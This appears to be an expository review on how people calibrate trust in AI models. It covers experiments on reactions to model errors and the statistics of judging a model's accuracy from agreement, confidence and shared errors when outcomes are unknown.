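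Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Confidence ratings in their largest experiment support this. Confidence in the model fell from 3.75 to 3.34 on a five-point scale among people who watched it, while people who watched only their own forecasts lost very little confidence in themselves. But the number of exact rankings these people expected from the model halved, from 30 to 15, and the number they expected from themselves also roughly halved, from 17 to 8, once they had seen their own results.

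People's choice of whether to bet on the model is harder to justify. In the largest experiment, among people who expected more exact rankings from the model than from themselves, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. So seeing a model err seems to make people less willing to bet on it, beyond what their estimates of its accuracy explain.

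The participants also had to choose once between the model and a human for all the forecasts that would earn money. People who work with a model's advice can follow it in one case and ignore it in the next, and the evidence from that setting is less discouraging. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people who learned the outcomes generally came to trust an accurate system more over time. Their trust fell after cases where they had followed the AI and it had done worse than they would have alone, and their own performance then fell too. These analyses were exploratory, so the pattern is tentative.

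Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They point out that an influential part of the literature on algorithm aversion, which seems to show the opposite, concerns people who have already seen an algorithm err. Both findings can be true if people start with high expectations of algorithms and lower them when they see errors.

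### First impressions

*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) directly tested how the order of good and bad advice affects trust, using a system that recommended houses. The 201 participants took part in three sessions within a week, each time searching for two houses that met a list of requirements. They could ask the system for a suggestion and check it against the listing. Within a session, its suggestions were either all right or all wrong, and the study used all eight possible orders of good and bad sessions. Participants rated their trust on a 12-item scale after each session. The analysis of trust left out 26 people who never used the system.

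When the system had only one good session, trust was higher if that session came first than if it came last. When it had two good sessions, their order made no significant difference. After a bad first session, trust rose in the second session and again in the third if both were good. People who had one good session at the start trusted the system about as much as people who had two good sessions at the end. Tolmeijer and colleagues take this as a further sign that first impressions matter.

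But these comparisons use each person's average trust over all three sessions, and that average depends on the order of the sessions even for someone who simply counts good and bad ones. Suppose this person treats each session as one case and starts with a flat prior. If only the first session is good, their estimates are 67%, 50% and 40%, an average of 52%. If only the last is good, they are 33%, 25% and 40%, an average of 33%. If the last two are good, the average is 48%, so one good session at the start produces slightly higher average trust than two at the end, even though the first session gets no extra weight. The counting rule also predicts an order effect when two sessions are good. The experiment did not detect one, but it had only about 25 people in each group.

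In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 participants judge 14 legal cases, each time before and after receiving algorithmic advice. The AI made its errors either early or late. Trust fell significantly after errors at either time but soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it recovered too. The researchers interpret this to mean that people who have seen a system perform well for a while tolerate an occasional mistake.

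The counting rule explains part of this. After seven correct answers, the counter in the table above bases her estimate on a longer record, so her first late error lowers it by 10 points, compared with 15 for her first early error. The difference would be larger if she had started with a weaker prior.

Other results on timing conflict. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* describes research in which early errors cost a system more trust than later ones, even if it was accurate afterwards. In a 2025 student study on the Berlin University Alliance website, people rated the system as more trustworthy when the error came early rather than late, but the timing made no significant difference to how much weight they gave the advice. When researchers ask about trust at the end of a session, people who saw a late error have had little time to regain trust. This alone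 could explain the Berlin result, even if an early error does more damage at the moment it happens.

Longer studies suggest that the effects of first experiences can last. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a doctoral dissertation from December 2025, combines the legal experiments with a delivery-planning task and interviews with logistics professionals who had used a planning tool for years. People did the delivery-planning task in four sessions over two weeks while the AI's performance changed. The dissertation concludes that some early experiences anchor people's behaviour, leading them to rely on the AI too much or too little for a while. People also grew more tolerant of an AI system's errors as they became more familiar with it, which the dissertation warns may not always be appropriate.

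People do not always lose trust in a model when they see it make errors over a long series of cases. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), one of the same group's legal experiments, people estimated jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from a model of either high or low accuracy. Their reliance on the advice did not decline over the series. People reported more trust in the accurate model, and reported trust rose as they used it. Human-like explanations increased trust only when the model was accurate.

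### Recovery after a run of confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examined how long people take to regain trust in an AI after a period of poor performance. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises so that nobody could look up the answers.

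The AI was normally right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. One group saw this behavior throughout. A second group saw ten normal questions, then five on which the AI was wrong and highly confident, then 45 normal ones. The first group bet 7 cents on average and judged the AI's answers correctly 89% of the time, while the second bet 5 cents and judged correctly 78% of the time. After the five confident errors, the second group earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents for people who never saw such errors.

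The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ |

The effect of a single confident error was small enough to be due to chance. The damage increased with the number of errors up to five, then levelled off. Bets barely recovered in the last 20 questions, although people's judgements of when the AI was right improved in most of the groups that had seen errors.

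People who saw five confident errors had good reason to stay cautious about confident answers, unless they realised that the errors all came from one short spell that had ended. The AI's accuracy over all 60 answers would still be about 64%, not far below its usual 70%, but these people were betting on answers that came with a confidence score. With the AI's normal settings, about 16 of the 60 answers would have a confidence above 70%, and all of them would be right. After the five confident errors, about 14 answers at that level would be right and 5 wrong.

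The caution also spread from one type of question to another. When the confident errors affected only mathematics questions or only trivia questions, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on the affected type and by 0.5 cents on the other. People thus judged the model partly separately on each type. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that their participants saw all 60 questions in one sitting, and that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction.

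### A fitted model of trust over time

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) applies the counting rule with separate weights to individual people. The model has four settings per person: the numbers of imaginary successes and failures she starts with, and the weights she gives to a success and to a failure. After each task, the model adds the relevant weight to the successes or the failures. Its predicted trust is the successes divided by the total.

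They tested it on 39 people who had worked through 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task. Each person steered four drones and looked for threats with the help of an automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. After every trial, the participants reported their trust, which the researchers expressed on a scale from 0 to 1.

To predict one person's trust, the model used the detector's record of successes and failures, that person's ratings on the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, and the settings that best fitted the other 38 people. Its typical error (root mean square) was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139 when Guo and Yang restricted them to the same performance record. The new model's error fell to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials.

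The advantage probably comes from the shrinking step. The older models let a failure on trial 90 change trust as much as a failure on trial 5, while most people's ratings moved a lot at first and then settled. But settled ratings are easy to predict, so it would also help to know how well simply repeating each person's last rating would have predicted the next one.

The model did not fit every participant. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three types: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the rule; "oscillators", whose trust swung widely; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low. Four of the 39 reported almost no trust throughout. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three types among 130 people who used a less reliable detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time. Disbelievers tended to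 score higher on neuroticism and expect less of the technology, and they were the least likely to follow the detector without checking. A decision tree based on seven personal characteristics put people in the right group 70% of the time.

Both studies use one trust rating for two kinds of advice. At every reliability level in Chung and Yang's experiment, the detector caught 80% of threats and raised false alarms at 40% of safe sites. The researchers lowered its overall reliability by making threats rarer. At 62% reliability, an alarm was right in only 8 of 44 cases and an all-clear in 54 of 56. A sensible user would ignore most alarms and believe almost every all-clear, a difference that a single rating can't capture.

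In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li, Lu and Yin question the usual assumption that people weigh costs and benefits each time they decide whether to rely on an AI. They propose a Markov model of reliance, in which a person's next state depends on their current one. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) applies computational modelling to people trying to spot deepfakes. The AI's advice improved their detection, and it made no difference whether they saw it straight away or after a first judgement.

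### Does an error cost more than a success earns?

An error usually lowers trust by more points than a success raises it, but this is true even of a person who weighs errors and successes equally. If she starts as though she had already seen the model be right nine times and wrong once, a success raises her estimate of its accuracy from 90% to about 91%, while an error lowers it to about 82%, a change nine times as large. With equal weights, the ratio of the loss to the gain equals the ratio of hits to misses in her record so far, so anyone who thinks a model is right more than half the time will react more strongly to an error. If the model is in fact 90% accurate, successes are nine times as common as errors, so the gains and losses balance on average.

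In a 2017 paper on the drinking-glass task, Yu and colleagues found that errors changed trust more than correct answers did. That alone is not evidence of bias. To establish bias, researchers have to show that people give errors more weight than the system's record justifies. Guo and Yang come closest, because their model estimates separate weights for successes and failures, and the weight on failures was larger for most participants.

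That result depends on what a trust rating means. If successes and failures have equal weight, the model's predicted trust must settle at the detector's true reliability. If someone knows that a detector is right 80% of the time but rates her trust at 0.6, the model can fit her ratings in the long run only by giving failures more weight. Her low rating may just reflect how she uses the scale, or how harmful a missed threat would be.

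Direct estimates of accuracy avoid this problem, and they support the opposite conclusion. In the 2019 experiment by Yu and colleagues, people's average estimates for the three most accurate systems were close to the truth. If people had counted each error twice, their estimate for the 80% system would have moved towards 67%. It seems likely that people give errors and correct answers about equal weight when they estimate accuracy, but that errors weigh more heavily on how they feel about a system and whether they choose to use it.

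A cleaner test would compare a person who expects 90% accuracy and sees an error with one who expects 10% and sees a success. If both are equally sure of their expectations and give errors and successes equal weight, their trust should move the same distance in opposite directions. Dhuliawala and colleagues came close to this test by showing another group five correct answers given with low confidence. These lowered later bets much less than five confident errors did, and the group later earned 4.2 cents per question, against 4.0. The comparison is not quite symmetrical, because the AI was normally right 70% of the time, so five wrong answers were more surprising than five right ones.

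## Estimating accuracy from agreement when errors are independent

A loan officer who has used a new model for a month has no repayment records to check it against, but she can see how often it agrees with her own first answers. If she knows her own accuracy and the model's errors are independent of hers, she can estimate the model's accuracy from that rate. But she will learn much more slowly than she would from outcomes, and she will underrate a good model if she overestimates her own accuracy.

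### From accuracy to agreement and back

Suppose the officer is right about 70 of 100 applicants and the model is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the model is equally accurate on the applicants she got right and the ones she got wrong.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 56 | 14 |
| Officer wrong | 24 | 6 |

They agree in 62 cases: the 56 where both are right and the 6 where both are wrong. If p is the person's accuracy and q the model's, the agreement rate A is:

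- A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A model that is only 60% accurate would agree with her in 54 cases out of 100, so a gap of 20 points in accuracy shrinks to a gap of 8 points in agreement. The formula also works backwards:

- q = (A − (1 − p)) ÷ (2p − 1)

If the officer is right 70% of the time and agrees with the model 62% of the time, the officer would estimate the model's accuracy as (0.62 − 0.30) ÷ 0.40, or 80%, without seeing any repayments.

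The divisor, 2p − 1, measures how much better than guessing she is. If she is right half the time, the divisor is zero and the formula fails, because she would agree with any model 50% of the time, however accurate it is. Agreement is informative about the model only to the extent that she does better than guessing.

Agreement separates more accurate models from less accurate ones more clearly when questions have more possible answers, because a person and a model that are both wrong will often choose different answers. If there are four options and wrong answers fall evenly on the three incorrect ones, the officer would agree with the 80% model in 58% of cases and with the 60% model in 46%, a gap of 12 points instead of 8 with two options.

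### How many cases agreement takes

When outcomes are known, the usual test needs about 80 cases per model to tell 80% accuracy from 60%. The same test works on agreement rates, but it needs more cases because the gap between the rates is smaller. How many more depends on the person's own accuracy.

| Her accuracy | Agreement with the 80% model | Agreement with the 60% model | Cases needed per model |
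|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 51% | 9,800 |
| 60% | 56% | 52% | 2,400 |
| 70% | 62% | 54% | 590 |
| 80% | 68% | 56% | 250 |
| 90% | 74% | 58% | 130 |
| 100% | 80% | 60% | 80 |

People who would gain most from a good model have the most trouble recognising one from agreement alone. Someone who is right 90% of the time has little use for either of the two models but can compare them in 130 cases, while someone who is right 60% of the time needs 2,400 cases.

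Small samples mislead people more often when they judge by agreement than when they count hits. If the officer tries each model on 20 cases and picks the one that agrees with her more often, she will choose the better model about seven times out of ten, compared with nine out of ten if she counted hits. After 62 agreements with a single model in 100 cases, its accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 100%, whereas 80 hits in 100 cases would narrow the range to about 72% to 88%.

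Outcomes can be faster to use than agreement even when they arrive slowly. Suppose the officer puts 20 applications a month through each model, approves half of them and learns after a year whether each loan is sound. She will have 80 outcomes per model after 20 months, but she would need almost two and a half years to collect 590 cases for the agreement test. One advantage of agreement is that it also covers the applicants she rejected.

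### Treating agreement as accuracy

A person may not correct for her own errors at all. Under the consensus strategy, she counts the model as right whenever it agrees with her and wrong whenever it doesn't, so her estimate of its accuracy is simply the agreement rate. The officer would put the 80% model at 62%. In general, the consensus strategy falls short of the truth by this much:

- q − A = (1 − p)(2q − 1)

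The shortfall is positive for any model that does better than chance, unless the person is always right, and it is largest for the best models. A perfect model disagrees with the officer exactly when she is wrong, so it scores 70%, her own accuracy. As Pescetelli and Yeung point out, someone who learns this way can never discover that an adviser is better than she is. A model that does worse than chance scores higher than its true accuracy. For example, a model with 40% accuracy scores 46%.

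The consensus strategy still ranks models correctly as long as the person does better than chance. With enough cases, she can reasonably use it to choose between two models, but it is a poor way to decide whether to follow either one instead of her own judgment.

The agreement rate is also useful when she doesn't know her own accuracy. If she and the model both do better than chance and their errors are independent, each is at least as accurate as their agreement rate. For example, if they agree 62% of the time, each is right at least 62% of the time.

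The consensus strategy is equivalent to setting p = 1 in the inverse formula, as though the person never made a mistake. Most people know they make some mistakes but may underestimate how many. The table shows what a person who is really 70% accurate would conclude about the two models, depending on how accurate she thinks she is.

| Her belief about her own accuracy | Estimate for the 80% model | Estimate for the 60% model |
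|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 63% |
| 70% | 80% | 60% |
| 80% | 70% | 57% |
| 90% | 65% | 55% |
| 100% | 62% | 54% |

A person who believes she is 90% accurate will estimate the 80% model's accuracy at 65% and see no reason to listen to it, although it is right more often than she is. Underestimating her own accuracy would make her overrate models, though she could notice a large enough error because the formula would give an accuracy above 100%. If she thought she was right only 60% of the time, it would put the 80% model at 110%.

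Overconfidence is probably the more common mistake. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* describes people as typically overconfident to begin with, and its experiments suggest that advice that agrees with them can make this worse. That would also change their estimate of the model's accuracy. If agreement raises a person's opinion of her own accuracy from 80% to 90%, a 62% agreement rate now implies that the model is 65% accurate instead of 70%.

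People may also start out trusting their own answers more than someone else's. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, asked 50 people to estimate the number of coins in six photographs and gave them advice that was always 20% above or below the true number. On scales from 0 to 6, participants' average confidence in their own estimates was 3.4 and their average trust in the advice was 2.2. They moved their estimates only 24% of the way towards the advice. They knew nothing about the adviser, so their low trust may have been sensible caution. But someone who starts with low trust and then judges accuracy by agreement has little chance of finding out that the advice is better than her own judgement.

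### Recovering everyone's accuracy from three judges

The inverse formula needs the person's own accuracy, which she may not know. A third judge, such as a second model, removes that need.

The calculation is simplest if accuracy and agreement both run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection. For each judge, let a = 2p − 1, so a judge with 70% accuracy has a = 0.4. For each pair of judges, let c = 2A − 1. Multiplying out the agreement formula shows that the two are related by a simple product:

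- c₁₂ = a₁ × a₂

Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels a₂ and a₃ and leaves a₁ squared, so:

- a₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ ÷ c₂₃)

Suppose the officer is 70% accurate and works with two models that are 80% and 90% accurate. She doesn't know any of these figures and sees only how often each pair of the three agrees.

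| Pair | Agreement rate | c |
|---|---|---|
| Officer and model 1 | 62% | 0.24 |
| Officer and model 2 | 66% | 0.32 |
| Model 1 and model 2 | 74% | 0.48 |

She gets √(0.24 × 0.32 ÷ 0.48) = 0.4 for herself, which is an accuracy of 70%. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the first model and 0.8 for the second, or accuracies of 80% and 90%. With 400 cases, the typical error in each accuracy figure would be about 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 2 if she knew the outcomes. The method is much less reliable when two of the judges are close to guessing, because their agreement with each other is barely above chance and the formula divides by a number near zero.

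The officer also learns her own accuracy, so overconfidence no longer distorts her estimate of the models. But the method works only if every pair of judges makes independent errors, and two models trained on the same loan records may well make the same mistakes.

The formula also assumes that each judge is equally accurate whichever answer is true. Suppose the officer and a model each correctly judge 90% of the applicants who would repay but only 50% of those who would default, and the two groups are the same size. Each is then 70% accurate overall. They agree on 82% of the first group and 50% of the second, which is 66% overall, but the formula predicts 58%. If the officer knew she was 70% accurate and applied the formula to the 66% agreement, she would conclude that the model was 90% accurate.

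Agreement rates alone cannot determine whether judges are mostly right or mostly wrong. Three judges with accuracies of 30%, 20% and 10% would agree with one another as often as judges with accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. Taking the positive square root assumes that the judges mostly do better than chance.

Statisticians have worked on this problem since at least 1979, when Dawid and Skene published *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which describes a way to estimate how often doctors make mistakes when nobody knows the patients' true condition. The method starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority view, and estimates each judge's error rates from it. It then improves the guess by giving more weight to the better judges, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. Each judge has separate error rates for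 each true answer, so the method doesn't need the symmetry assumption. For yes-or-no questions, it needs at least three judges. Later researchers have used it to combine labels from large numbers of online workers.

### Counting confident answers for more

Besides knowing how often she is right on average, a person is usually surer of some answers than of others. Under the confidence-weighted strategy, she gives more weight to agreement or disagreement with the model when she was sure of her own answer.

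Bayes' rule says how much more. Let c, now without subscripts, be her confidence in her answer on a particular case, meaning the probability that it is right. Before she sees the model's answer, she thinks the model has a probability q of being right on any case. If they agree, either both are right, which has a probability of cq, or both are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − c)(1 − q). The chance that the model is right is the first possibility's share of the total:

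- If they agree: cq ÷ (cq + (1 − c)(1 − q))

If they disagree, either the model is right and she is wrong, with a probability of (1 − c)q, or she is right and the model is wrong, with a probability of c(1 − q). So:

- If they disagree: (1 − c)q ÷ ((1 − c)q + c(1 − q))

Suppose a person thinks a model is right 70% of the time. If she is 90% sure of her own answer, agreement raises the chance that the model is right on this case to 95%, and disagreement lowers it to 21%. If she is only 60% sure, agreement raises it to 78%, and disagreement lowers it to 61%. Even after that disagreement, the model is more likely to be right than she is, so she should switch to its answer and hardly change her opinion of the model.

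She can add these probabilities to her record as fractions of a hit. Suppose her estimate of 70% has the weight of ten cases, seven hits and three misses. The table shows how one more case would change it.

| Her confidence | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70.7% | 69.2% |
| 90% | 72.3% | 65.5% |
| 100% | 72.7% | 63.6% |

The bottom row shows the consensus strategy, which treats every answer as certain. She would conclude the same thing if she learned that her answer was correct.

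Confidence makes learning faster when it separates good answers from bad ones. Suppose the officer is 90% accurate on half of her cases and guesses on the other half, so that her overall accuracy is still 70%. She can ignore the guesses because they give her no information about the model. She needs about 130 of the other cases to tell an 80% model from a 60% one, or about 270 cases in all instead of 590.

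This only works if her confidence is calibrated, and people's confidence is at least somewhat informative. In Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (2024), people were more confident on average when they were right than when they were wrong, both when comparing boxes of dots and when judging whether historical events happened before or after a given date. When they placed a marker on a timeline instead, their average error was 11 years with the narrowest marker and 19 years with the widest.

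If she knows nothing about the model and starts at q = 0.5, the chance that the model is right simplifies to c if it agrees and 1 − c if it disagrees. Pescetelli and Yeung build their model of the strategy on this special case. If a judge is 80% sure and an adviser disagrees, the adviser gets a credit of 0.2, whereas the consensus strategy would give zero.

They argue that weighting by confidence lets a judge learn that an adviser is more accurate than she is, which the consensus strategy cannot do. But simply adding up these credits is not enough. An officer who is 90% sure of half her answers and guesses the rest would give the 80% model an average credit of about 60%, lower than the 62% it gets from the consensus strategy. Even a perfect model would score only 66%, less than her own 70%. This happens because every case starts again from q = 0.5, as if she had learned nothing from the others.

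She can fix this by replacing 0.5 in the formulas with her new estimate and going through the same cases again. With enough cases, repeating this moves the estimate for the 80% model from 60% to 66%, then to 70%, until it settles at 80%. Dawid and Skene used the same kind of repeated improvement. Few people would do it in their heads, but the claim that confidence can reveal a superior adviser holds for a judge who does something like it.

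### Is it reasonable to judge a source by agreement?

Economists and philosophers have studied the same question for newspapers, witnesses and other sources of information. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006), a consumer who reasons by Bayes' rule and is unsure of a news source's quality rates it more highly when its reports fit what he already expected.

Suppose a source is equally likely to be good, with 90% accuracy, or useless, with 50%, and it reports on something the reader is 90% sure of. A good source will confirm his view 82% of the time and a useless one 50% of the time, so a confirming report raises the chance that the source is good from 50% to 62%. A contradicting report lowers it to 26%. If the reader is entitled to be 90% sure, a source that contradicts him is more likely to be useless.

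In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, firms that want a reputation for quality have a reason to slant their reports towards what their customers already believe. This slant can leave everyone in the market worse off. The model predicts less slant when customers get independent evidence about what is true.

*How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) examines when such reasoning works by simulating agents who otherwise reason well but don't know the quality of their evidence. It compares agents who judge a source by outcomes with agents who judge it by whether its reports match their expectations. It also identifies conditions in which no strategy would help.

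Jaquiery and Yeung argue that two people who are both responding to the truth will agree more often the more accurate they are, provided that they don't share biases. Their agreement is then evidence about the truth. They are answering an objection they raise themselves, that it is circular for a person to trust a model because it agrees with her and then become surer of her opinions because a trusted model shares them.

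That reply works as long as the person doesn't use the same answer twice. If she is 90% sure of an answer and a model that she thinks is 70% accurate agrees, the chance that they are both right is 95%. She would be making the mistake of using her answer twice if she then concluded that the model is 95% accurate, put that figure back into the formula for the same case and became 99.5% sure. But she can use what she learned about the model on earlier cases to decide how far to trust it on the next one, since her answers to those cases are separate evidence.

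The objection does apply to the starting assumption that she is right more often than not. Suppose an officer is wrong about 70% of an unusual group of applicants but believes she is right about 70% of them. A model that is 80% accurate will agree with her in 38% of those cases. From this she will calculate that the model is right only 20% of the time, and more cases will make her more confident in that estimate. The agreement rate can't reveal her mistake. She needs some outside evidence about her own accuracy, such as the score that Pescetelli and Yeung's participants saw after every block, but she doesn't need to know the outcome of each case.

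In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2023) build the assumption into a formal model of people who never learn the truth about the issues they read about. Each person compares what sources report with her own reasoning, which she assumes is unbiased. If it is in fact unbiased and she knows how accurate it is, her trust in each source eventually matches the source's true accuracy, even if her reasoning is quite inaccurate.

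When a person's reasoning is only weakly related to the truth, it will be only weakly related even to a perfect source, so she has to draw large conclusions from small differences in agreement. In the inverse formula, each extra percentage point of agreement adds 2.5 points to the estimate of the model's accuracy if the person is 70% accurate, and 10 points if she is 55% accurate. Gentzkow and colleagues show that a small bias in a person's reasoning can therefore lead to large errors about which sources to trust.

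### Telling good advisers from poor ones without feedback

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They formed views of their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Some of this asymmetry would also appear if people gave good and bad advice equal weight.

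Jaquiery and Yeung cite that work as evidence that people can tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. *Psychology of advisor choice*, a chapter of Jaquiery's thesis, cites it for learning from objective feedback, so it is unclear whether the work supports the stronger claim.

Accuracy would be easier to judge from agreement when the answer is a number, as in the timeline task that Jaquiery and Yeung modelled partly on Yaniv and Kleinberger's, because a person can see how far apart two answers are as well as whether they match. Suppose her guesses at historical dates are typically 15 years out, a good adviser's 5 years and a poor adviser's 30. If their errors are independent, she will typically differ from the good adviser by about 16 years and from the poor one by about 34. Around 15 questions with each would usually be enough to tell them apart, even if she never learns a correct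 date.

Jaquiery and Yeung tested the harder yes-or-no version. In one experiment, 50 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, and the program adjusted the difficulty to keep them right about 71% of the time. They judged 60 cases with an adviser who was 80% accurate and 60 with one who was 60% accurate, without learning whether any answers were right. By design, the advisers agreed with them 62.6% and 54.2% of the time, respectively. In 60 further cases, participants chose which adviser to hear from, and they chose the more accurate one 57% of the time.

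That preference is real but weak. Someone who counted agreements and always chose the adviser with more of them would have picked the better adviser about 83% of the time. Most participants leaned only slightly towards the better adviser, while a few strongly preferred it. The accuracy each person happened to see did not significantly predict how strong their preference was, so the experiment gives little direct evidence about how people told the advisers apart.

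In a second experiment, 28 people judged whether events happened before or after a given date. They were right 59% of the time and saw 15 cases with each adviser. The advisers were 80% and 59% accurate, so they agreed with participants about 55% and 52% of the time. People chose the better adviser 45% of the time, which is not reliably different from chance. Even someone who counted agreements carefully would have chosen the better adviser only about 58% of the time, and reliably telling the two apart would have taken about 2,700 cases with each.

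Another 34 people did the same task but learned the correct answer after each case with the two advisers. They chose the better adviser 67% of the time. If they had counted each adviser's correct answers perfectly, they would have chosen the better one about 90% of the time, so people with feedback also fell well short of what the evidence allowed.

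## How shared errors inflate the estimate

Suppose the loan officer and her model both learned from years in which self-employed applicants rarely repaid. Both may now reject self-employed applicants who would repay, and she sees each of these shared errors as an agreement. When a model repeats a person's mistakes, judging it by agreement can make it look much more accurate than it is.

### Agreement about wrong answers

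On a yes-or-no question, let a₁ be the chance that the model agrees with her when she is right, and a₀ the chance that it agrees when she is wrong. (These have nothing to do with the symbols in the three-judge formula.) When she is right, a model that agrees is also right. When she is wrong, a model that agrees is also wrong. With p for her accuracy, as before, the model's agreement rate A and its accuracy q are:

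- A = p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀
- q = p × a₁ + (1 − p) × (1 − a₀)

The cases she got right add the same amount to both, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

- A − q = (1 − p)(2a₀ − 1)

Agreement overstates the model's accuracy if the model repeats more than half of the officer's errors, and understates it if the model repeats fewer than half. In the table, the officer and all five models are each right on 70 of 100 applicants. The last column gives the estimate she would get from the inverse formula, which corrects for her own errors but assumes they are independent of the model's.

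| Share of her 30 errors the model repeats | Agreement rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 25% |
| 30% (independent errors) | 58% | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 100% |
| 80% | 88% | 145% |
| 100% | 100% | 175% |

The gap between agreement and accuracy can't exceed the officer's own error rate, because 2a₀ − 1 lies between −1 and 1. Someone who is right 95% of the time can misjudge the model's accuracy by at most five points, while the officer can misjudge it by up to 30. A model that makes fewer than half as many mistakes as she does can't repeat more than half of hers, so agreement always understates its accuracy. The risk of overrating a model is greatest when its accuracy is close to hers or lower.

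With more than two possible answers, the model can also give a different wrong answer from hers. The gap between agreement and accuracy is then (1 − p) times the difference between the chance that the model repeats her wrong answer and the chance that it gives the right one. Agreement overstates accuracy if, when she is wrong, the model repeats her answer more often than it gives the right one.

### Why correcting for her own errors can backfire

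The consensus strategy, which takes the agreement rate as the model's accuracy, is in one way more robust to shared errors than the inverse formula. It normally underestimates a good model's accuracy, and a moderate amount of shared error raises the estimate. In the table, the two effects cancel out at 50%.

The inverse formula overrates a model as soon as the model repeats more of a person's errors than an independent model would. Suppose a person makes 30 errors on 100 applicants, and a model that is 80% accurate repeats 9 of them instead of the 6 expected under independence. They then agree on 68 applicants. The consensus strategy estimates the model's accuracy at 68%, 12 points too low, and the inverse formula estimates it at 95%, 15 points too high. An estimate above 100% would show her that something is wrong with her assumptions, but 95% is plausible, so she may not notice the problem.

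A third judge helps only if that judge's errors are also independent. In the earlier example, the officer was 70% accurate and used two models that were 80% and 90% accurate and agreed with each other on 74% of cases. If the models shared some errors and agreed on 84%, the three-judge formula would put the officer at 67% and the models at 86% and 98%. The extra agreement between the models would raise their estimates and lower the officer's, because she doesn't share their errors.

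### Error consistency

To measure shared error, researchers often use error consistency, or kappa. It compares how often two judges are right or wrong together with how often they would be if their errors were independent:

- κ = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

If two judges with accuracies p and q make independent errors, the expected share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). On yes-or-no questions, the observed share is the agreement rate. Kappa is 0 if the errors are independent, 1 if the judges always succeed and fail together, and negative if each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

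The expected agreement has to be subtracted first because two accurate judges will often agree. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, note that two independent judges who are each 95% accurate will be right or wrong together on 90.5% of cases. They also show that kappa is a rescaled covariance, so it measures whether the same cases are hard for a model and for people.

For the five models in the table, kappa runs from −0.43 to 1. Agreement overstates the accuracy of a 70% accurate model when kappa is above 0.29, and that of an 80% accurate model when kappa is above 0.47. When kappa is between those values, agreement overstates the first model's accuracy and understates the second's. Calculating kappa requires the true outcomes, so a researcher can do it but a person without feedback can't.

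### How many errors people and models share

Athreya and Malladi scored 45 vision models on 80 silhouettes of objects such as bears and bicycles, which ten people had sorted into 16 categories in an earlier study. The average kappa between two people was 0.49. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the average person, only four reached that level.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa, 0.59, and was right on 77.5% of the silhouettes. Claude Sonnet 5 had a kappa of 0.32 and was right on 82.5%. With only two possible labels, these figures would imply that the average person agreed with Opus 4.6 on 84% of the silhouettes and with Sonnet 5 on 76%. Someone judging by agreement would have preferred the less accurate model. The accuracy gap is only four silhouettes, though, and could be due to chance.

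Kappa is also hard to estimate precisely. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed a well-known comparison of vision models with people and found that each model's confidence interval overlapped a neighbouring model's. The comparison's main conclusion, that people are more consistent with one another than models are with people, still held. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those that models usually train on, gives kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people.

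Errors overlap in a similar way when people and models judge text. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 3,957 questions of the kind people face when overseeing AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is safe. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of them and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so both were wrong on 22%. Sonnet was therefore wrong on 59% of the questions the committee missed, compared with 35% of all questions.

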